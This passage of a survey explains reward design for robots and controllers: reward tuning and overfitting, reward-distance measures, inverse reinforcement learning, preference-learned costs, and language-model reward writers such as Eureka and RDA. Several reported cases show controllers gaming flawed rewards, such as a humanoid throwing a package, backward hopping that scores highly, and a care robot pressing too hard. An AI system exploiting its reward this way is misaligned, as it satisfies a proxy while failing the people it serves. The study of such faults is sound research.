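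The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the simulated trips are only 20 to 40 metres long and consist entirely of difficult driving. Crashes per trip are a fairer measure, but the intersection reward still favours driving even if the car crashes on nearly one crossing in six, and the crowd reward even if it crashes on nearly one trip in 26.

### Would a large penalty stop the car from driving?

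One objection is that a car with such a large penalty would never learn to drive. A beginner that crashes on one trip in ten would average about −100,000 per trip, compared with 0 for staying parked. Staying parked would therefore be the right choice at that skill level, but the car would then get no practice.

Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses defining the task with training the learner. A penalty low enough to keep a beginner driving is too low for a skilled driver, so no fixed value suits the learner throughout training. The true reward should reflect the acceptable risk and stay the same. To help the learner, the designer can start training from a policy that already drives fairly well, or use a low crash penalty as temporary shaping and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

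This answers the objection in principle, but they did not test it, and the plasma experiments with changing rewards suggest that the timing matters. Ordinary simulated driving would also provide very little information about whether the policy is safe enough, because a car meeting the target would drive 100,000 ten-kilometre trips between crashes.

### Tuning a reward until the controller behaves

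Most designers train a controller, watch what it does, adjust the reward and try again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way.

A designer who tunes a reward may overfit it to one algorithm, one set of settings and one length of training, so that it works badly with others. This also distorts research, because comparisons between algorithms favour the one the designer used to tune the reward.

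Booth and colleagues measured the effect in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers chose nine possible values for each number, removed combinations that were obviously wrong, and trained agents on the remaining 5,196 rewards, ten times each.

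They then ranked the rewards by the true score and compared the rankings under different settings. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| What changed | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

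A correlation of 0.07 means that two rewards keep the same order only about 54% of the time, ignoring ties. One reward gave an average true score of about 94,000 over training at γ = 0.8 and about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

Changing the discount factor γ can change which policy is best, so those results mix that effect with overfitting. Changing the learning rate only affects how the agent learns, so that row is cleaner evidence of overfitting. Chance probably accounts for some of the disagreement, since each average covers only ten runs. But when the researchers repeated the most extreme cases up to 1,000 times, the differences remained.

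### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

Booth and colleagues also gave the task to 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the best performers earned a bonus. The participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards.

Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward that was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. The researchers found this by computing the best policy for each reward directly, so the errors were not due to poor learning. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were close together and failed when they were in opposite corners.

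The usual mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed, without adding up the rewards over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. The longest route to the food takes nine steps, and the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way. Staying at the water avoids that risk and earns 0.3 on most steps.

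To measure overfitting, the researchers used three standard algorithms to train new agents on every reward that a participant had tried. Among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. In one case the discarded reward scored about 138,000 and the final one about 1,000. The test did not account for which algorithm each participant had chosen, so it shows that the final rewards did not carry over well to other algorithms, but not that they were the best match for the participant's own setup. These results come from a single toy task.

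Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward, a problem version that states the task and a training version that is treated as a setting of the learning algorithm. The designer can then tune the training version freely and judge every result by the problem version. Knox and colleagues allow the designer to change the problem version only if watching the controller has changed the designer's view of what the task requires.

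### Tests with a few runs

During training, the program should record task measures, such as a car's arrivals, crashes and journey times, separately from the reward. Comparing these measures with the return helps to distinguish a wrong reward from a failure to learn. However, only three of the eight closely examined driving papers that used reward shaping reported returns.

Measuring a robot's behavior separately from its reward can reveal faults in the reward. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

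Designers can also write deliberately bad policies and score them, which requires no training. The same paper did this for two tasks in which a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. A few lines of code made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these scripts earned about as much reward as the best learned policies. Nine of the 67 learned policies had reached at least 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A high score for a bad script proves the reward has a fault, but a low score rules out only that exploit.

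The choice of test situations matters too. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) used a program to search for driving scenes that would help a simulated designer correct a reward. This search did better than choosing scenes at random or by how hard they looked. One useful scene was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward led the autonomous car to crash.

### Comparing rewards without training

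Testing a reward by training a controller on it can mislead a designer, because the learner may fail even when the reward is good, or behave well in the test environment even when the reward is bad. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks A first but C above B. The controller correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

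They propose a measure called EPIC distance, which compares two rewards directly. It first removes any potential-based shaping. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for a randomly drawn command and next state, starting from state $x$, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over all states. Each reward becomes

$$C(x,u,x') = R(x,u,x') + \gamma\, m(x') - m(x) - \gamma \bar m .$$

If a designer adds a potential-based bonus to $R$, the changes in $m$ cancel it exactly. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards, which does not depend on their scale. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, so it is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

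A robot can be at its charger or away from it, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The task reward is 1 for every step that ends at the charger. One designer doubles this reward and adds a potential-based bonus, with a potential of 4 at the charger. Another designer adds 3 for each arrival and subtracts nothing for leaving.

| | Task reward | Doubled, with potential-based bonus | With arrival bonus |
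|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the charger | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave the charger | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Stay at the charger | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain correlation with the task reward | 1 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| EPIC distance from the task reward | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

With the arrival bonus, the best policy is to keep leaving the charger and coming back. Plain correlation still ranks that reward as closer to the task than the harmless one, while EPIC ranks them correctly. A designer who has written the true reward and the training reward separately can use EPIC to check the shaping.

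Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits how much a controller can lose by optimising one instead of the other, even if the dynamics change. The limit is often loose, because it grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$ and with how poorly the sampled transitions cover what the controllers do. Outside benchmarks, a designer also rarely has a true reward to compare with.

Computing the distance exactly requires every conceivable transition, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes is feasible only in small environments. Some of those transitions may be physically impossible, such as a cart jumping from one end of its track to the other in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward can be inaccurate on such transitions and therefore defines a distance that uses the system's dynamics.

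Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also include the dynamics. They prove that their distances give both upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss, so a large distance is informative as well as a small one. But the result applies only to the environment whose dynamics are used, whereas EPIC is meant to carry over to others.

### Checks that later papers have adopted

Later researchers have done the most to automate the preference check. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score for how well a reward's ranking of runs matches a person's. The score also covers probability distributions over runs, so a designer could include gambles like the one between arriving and crashing. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses such a score to tune rewards and to learn them from data.

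*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes CARD, a system in which a language model writes the rewards. Before training on a new reward, CARD checks that the reward ranks successful runs from earlier rounds above failed ones. The paper also uses EPIC distance to measure how much rewards change between rounds, and suggests that most revisions mainly adjust the weights.

Automating the whole cycle of training and revision doesn't remove the risk of overfitting. Knox and colleagues expect that it may also affect rewards that a program has optimised. In driving research, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) repeats the warning about rewards that score crashing above waiting, but still lists a framework for validating rewards as future work.

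Automated preference checks also depend on how well people can judge a run. In the 2026 study, two authors watched videos and rated whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 for simple arm movements but only 0.26 for humanoids, where success can depend on quantities that are hard to judge by eye, such as forward speed.

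## Can the objective be inferred or generated instead of written by hand?

A designer who can't write a good objective may still be able to demonstrate the task, choose the better of two attempts, or describe the task in words. A program can then try to infer a cost or reward from that evidence. The designer then usually doesn't have to choose weights, but does have other work, such as collecting demonstrations or judging the results.

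### Which cost does a controller minimise?

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman reversed the LQR problem. He asked whether every linear controller that stabilises a linear system is optimal for some cost consisting of a quadratic penalty on the state plus a quadratic penalty on the command. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) reports that he found that not all of them are, and worked out which ones are. Recovering a cost from observed behaviour is now called inverse optimal control.

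For the cart, the answer follows from the formulas for the LQR gains. With the weight on effort set to 1, they can be solved for the other two weights:

$$w_p = k_p^2, \qquad w_v = k_v^2 - 2k_p .$$

If an engineer observes a position gain of 1 and a speed gain of 2, the weights are 1 on position and 2 on speed. A cart with both gains equal to 1 also comes to rest on the mark, after overshooting it by about 33 centimetres. But the formula then gives a weight of −1 on speed, which would reward the cart for moving, so no meaningful cost makes this controller optimal.

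When a suitable cost exists, there are always others. Doubling every weight changes nothing. Neither does adding the product $pv$ to the cost of the first cart, because over a whole run it adds up to

$$\int_0^\infty p\,v\,dt = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(0)^2,$$

which is the same for every controller that brings the cart to the mark. This is the continuous-time version of potential-based shaping, and no amount of watching the cart would reveal whether the designer had included it.

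*Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) examines whether any quadratic cost fits an observed controller and whether only one does. It also covers the search for an approximate solution when none fits. Engineers may have only noisy recordings of a system's movements instead of the controller's exact gains. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) estimates the cost from such recordings.

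### Inverse reinforcement learning

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the same problem for Markov decision processes in 2000, according to *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020). In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an expert and looks for a reward that the expert's behaviour maximises.

Many rewards pass this test, including a reward of zero everywhere. Under that reward, every policy has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The program needs another rule to choose among the rewards that pass.

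A common choice is the maximum-entropy method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. It assumes that the expert follows a path with probability proportional to $e^{\text{return}}$, so better paths are more likely but mistakes are possible. Suppose an expert takes the left of two routes ten times in a row. Under a zero reward, both routes are equally likely, so the probability of this record is about 0.001. Under a reward that gives the left route 2 more than the right one, the probability is about 0.28, so this reward is a much better explanation of the expert's choices.

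This rule can't distinguish between rewards that agree on everything the expert had a chance to do, just as the training reward didn't determine whether the cart should stop on the mark or half a metre before the end of the track. The designer no longer has to choose weights, but must find an expert, choose the features the reward may depend on, and make sure the demonstrations include the cases that matter.

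### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a reward that a designer has already written. Designers usually have particular situations in mind and check that the reward works there, so the method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in those situations and makes the controller act cautiously elsewhere.

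The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells a robot crosses. The return for a path is then $w^\top\phi$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $\phi$ is the list of feature totals for that path. The method has four steps.

1. Plan with the written reward $\tilde w$ in the training environment, and record the average feature totals $\tilde\phi$ of the robot's paths.
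2. For each candidate $w$ for the true reward, compute $w^\top\tilde\phi$, the return this behaviour would have if $w$ were what the designer wanted.
3. Turn these returns into probabilities, on the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:
$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\, P(w).$$
4. In a new environment, draw a sample of candidates from this distribution and choose the path whose worst return across the sample is highest.

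$P(w)$ is the candidate's prior probability, before the written reward is taken into account, and $\beta$ sets how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate doesn't become more probable just by scoring all behaviour highly. Computing $Z(w)$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for each of those rewards. One approximation uses a sample of them. Another runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had given $\beta$ demonstrations with feature totals $\tilde\phi$.

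Suppose the designer tested a robot on dirt and grass, and it now meets lava. No path in training could cross lava, so the lava total was zero whatever reward the designer wrote. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, and its probabilities don't change. Suppose the weight is equally likely to be −20, 0 or 20. The robot can cross three dirt cells, at −1 each, and one lava cell, or it can go around the lava over eight dirt cells.

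| Weight on lava | Return through the lava | Return going round |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −23 | −8 |
| 0 | −3 | −8 |
| 20 | 17 | −8 |
| Average | −3 | −8 |
| Worst case | −23 | −8 |

A robot that maximised the worst-case return would drive around the lava, whereas one that maximised the average return would drive through it, as it would if the written reward gave lava a weight of zero.

### The lava experiment

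Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the cells in the test maps were lava. They counted how many runs entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer had never given lava a meaningful weight. In another, two sensors agreed about every cell in training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. A reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

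In the harder versions, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 numbers describing each cell. When the designer fitted a reward directly to those numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar ground, the results were much the same as before. When the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, and a single lava cell labelled as a target could attract the robot.

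The same caution would make the robot go round the unfamiliar cell in the table even if it contained gold worth 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should instead ask the designer about such cases. The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates, and they tested it only with rewards that are weighted sums of features. It removes the need to foresee and penalise every hazard, but the designer still has to write a reward that works in training and describe the world in terms that let the hazard show up as unfamiliar.

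### Learning an MPC cost from comparisons

Choosing the better of two runs is often easier than demonstrating a task or writing a reward for it. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, use such choices to fit the cost in an MPC controller. They look for a cost $\sigma$ that makes the recorded choices as likely as possible, where the probability of preferring run $i$ to run $j$ is

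$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\sigma(i) - \sigma(j)}} .$$

If run $i$ costs 1 less than run $j$, for example, the probability is 0.73. Because $\sigma$ gives a cost for a single run, the engineer can put it straight into the MPC problem and keep the model and the constraints as they are. A standard classifier that takes both runs as one input could also predict the choice, but it would not give a cost for each run.

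They tested the method on a simulated system of three masses joined by springs, with limited forces on the outer two. The data came from 50 runs under LQR controllers with random weights. Despite the paper's title, no people took part. The preferred run was the one with the lower cost under a quadratic formula with hidden weights, and the method had to recover a cost that gave the same preferences.

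| Comparisons used for fitting | Correct predictions on 500 test pairs | Average cost of the MPC controller (hidden weights = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 |

With 1,000 comparisons, the controller was almost as good as one that used the hidden weights. The learned weights often looked quite different from the hidden ones, though, with large terms that multiplied one state by another. An engineer should therefore not read them as a description of what the person values. (The accuracies are also slightly flattering, since Krupa and colleagues fitted each cost 20 times and kept the one that did best on the test pairs.)

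In a second test, the formula ranked runs by how soon they settled and used the smaller peak force only to break ties. A quadratic cost can't represent this ranking exactly. With 20 comparisons, the learned cost predicted 90.6% of the test choices, compared with 83.2% for random weights, but its controller was slower, with a median settling time of 16 steps instead of 10. Predicting choices between existing runs is easier than producing a good new run, because the optimiser searches for the run with the lowest learned cost, which may be unlike any run in the data.

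With 1,000 comparisons, the median fell to 8 steps, but the average peak force rose from 0.52 to 2.38. The researchers had removed the force limits for this test, and force was barely part of the preference.

With comparisons, the engineer doesn't have to balance the weights by hand, but still has to choose the form of the cost and supply the limits. A flexible cost, such as a neural network, doesn't guarantee stability. The tests also leave out the mistakes real people make, such as when the claw in front of the camera fooled the raters.

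### Eureka

Since 2023, most work on automating rewards has used language models to write them as code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) was the starting point, and it used GPT-4. The model receives a task description and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. It writes 16 reward functions, and the program trains a controller on each and scores it with a separate measure of success. GPT-4 then receives the best reward, its score and a record of how each term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. A search lasts five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches for each task, so one task could require up to 400 training runs.

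Eureka's rewards outperformed rewards written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot, even though the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards. But the experts had not tried and scored hundreds of versions, as Eureka did, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the model's ability to write rewards and how much from the amount of search.

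Eureka also depends on the separate measure of success, which the benchmarks supplied. For 20 of the tasks, this measure was whether the robot had succeeded. Such a check is often much easier to write than a reward that can train a controller, and for these tasks Eureka takes over most of the tedious work. When success is hard to define, the designer still has to work out how to measure it. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) make this criticism in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* and have language models write the success measures too. Their system matched or beat Eureka, but its average candidate failed, so they recommend running the search several times and keeping the best result.

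### Racing without a measure of success

Good sportsmanship is hard to define. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Subramanian and colleagues gave a language model a one-line task for a racing game: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained drivers on five of them. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, compared the drivers in pairs. One of the researchers then watched the winner and wrote comments for the next round.

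They compared the results with GT Sophy, a driver that beats top human players and was trained with a reward that experts had refined over a long time. A new driver counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five Sophy drivers.

| Method | Valid drivers | Finished higher than Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Five drivers per round, with a person's comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
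| One driver per round, with a person's comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five drivers per round, with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The system could match an expert reward without a numerical measure of success, but it did so reliably only with a person's help. A few written comments replaced a great deal of tuning. The final check still relied on contact time and time off the track, which people had chosen as proxies for sportsmanship.

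The vision-language model agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs, close to the 79% on which the judges agreed with each other. The judges saw only video. When the model was also limited to video, it agreed with them on only 63% of pairs, so much of its accuracy came from numerical data from the race. The program also rejected rewards that contradicted earlier comparisons, as in the preference check. This filter needed about 100 comparisons to become clearly better than guessing, and no search collected more than 40, so it probably contributed little. All the races used one car on one track.

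### Watching how the robot succeeds

A measure of success may not capture how the robot succeeds. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package and push it to a target. With the reward Eureka generated, the humanoid threw the package to the target instead.

Their system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks and uses a vision-language model to evaluate videos of each trained controller, scoring every subtask and describing what went wrong. In one round, the model detected that the humanoid was leaning on the box with its torso. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the box by the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so pushing without both hands earned none of that reward. Over the search, the humanoid's alignment with the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1,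 although it had been delivering the box since early on.

| Reward | Tabletop tasks: alignment, success | Humanoid tasks: alignment, success |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 0.68, 0.74 | 0.25, 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.47, slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.42 |

Watching the robot mattered more on the humanoid tasks, which are longer and offer more ways to complete the task badly. However, there were only four such tasks, and GPT-4.1, rather than people, gave the alignment scores. RDA had selected its rewards using visual judgements from GPT-5, another OpenAI model, so the two models may miss the same faults.

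*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) also learns from videos. It keeps a record of every attempt so that it can return to an earlier reward when later changes make things worse. It targets faults such as a four-legged robot that should trot but pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the others. People preferred its results in 51 to 63% of comparisons, a modest advantage. When a simulated robot had to crawl sideways like a crab, a video model gave ROOT the highest alignment score, 4.44 out of 5. But the robot's feet followed the intended pattern only 48% of the time, compared with 65% for an older method that the video model scored at 2.72.

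### Six methods under the same conditions

These systems use different language models, learning algorithms and amounts of training, so their published results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rebuilds them in a common benchmark called BIRD. In BIRD's loop, a model writes candidate rewards, and the program checks them, trains a controller on each, evaluates the controllers and selects the rewards to revise next.

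The study compared six methods, including Eureka and RDA, on up to 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and each search trained 40 controllers, except for CARD, which trained four. REvolve, which keeps several groups of promising rewards instead of only the best one, was the most consistent. It came first everywhere except on the humanoid tasks, where RDA did better. No other method consistently beat the rest. CARD did worse, but by less than expected given how few controllers it trained.

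The researchers also switched 30 design choices on and off, using three of the methods and nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each controller that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last one
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

The other 26, including many that the researchers had expected to work, had small or uncertain effects. With 30 tests, chance could make about one useless choice look helpful. Ranking by task success also requires somebody to have defined success.

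Next they started from RDA and tried 24 combinations of choices on four tasks. The best combination raised the success rate by 0.21. One version of it ranked rewards by the benchmark's own reward, and another ranked them by a vision-language model's ratings. These two versions took first and second place overall, even when the tasks used to develop them were excluded.

The successful rewards did not converge on the reward the benchmark's designers had written. Over five rounds, the EPIC distance to that reward fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and arm task, and rose in 10. A smaller distance also did not predict a better controller. Quite different objectives can lead to similar behaviour, as with Kalman's controllers.

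### What the human raters saw

The benchmark's scores have the same weakness as any other proxy. For most of the 257 video clips, the two authors who rated completion also rated whether the robot had moved naturally. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. They disagreed little about the humanoids, which received the lowest possible naturalness rating 70 times out of 73. As described above, even the highest-scoring humanoids looked unnatural, and a script that hopped backwards scored about as well. A better search would probably find more behaviour of this kind, because the reward used to evaluate the search is already high for such behaviour.

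Two raters who know the project are a small and unrepresentative sample, but few people would call backward hopping a good walk. The care robot that pressed too hard on its patient's arm is a harder case, because video doesn't show how hard a tool is pressing. Raters gave the assistive robots an average completion score of 0.45, compared with 0.24 from the benchmark, partly because the camera often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient at all.

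A vision-language model has the same difficulty. For poor controllers, its ratings were about as close to the benchmark's scores as people's ratings were, but for the best ones its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people's stayed near 0.23. It was therefore least reliable when choosing between the controllers a designer would be most likely to use. The study recommends giving the model relevant measurements along with the video, such as the robot's speed if the task is about speed. For the care robot, these would include contact force, but the designer must first know that force matters.
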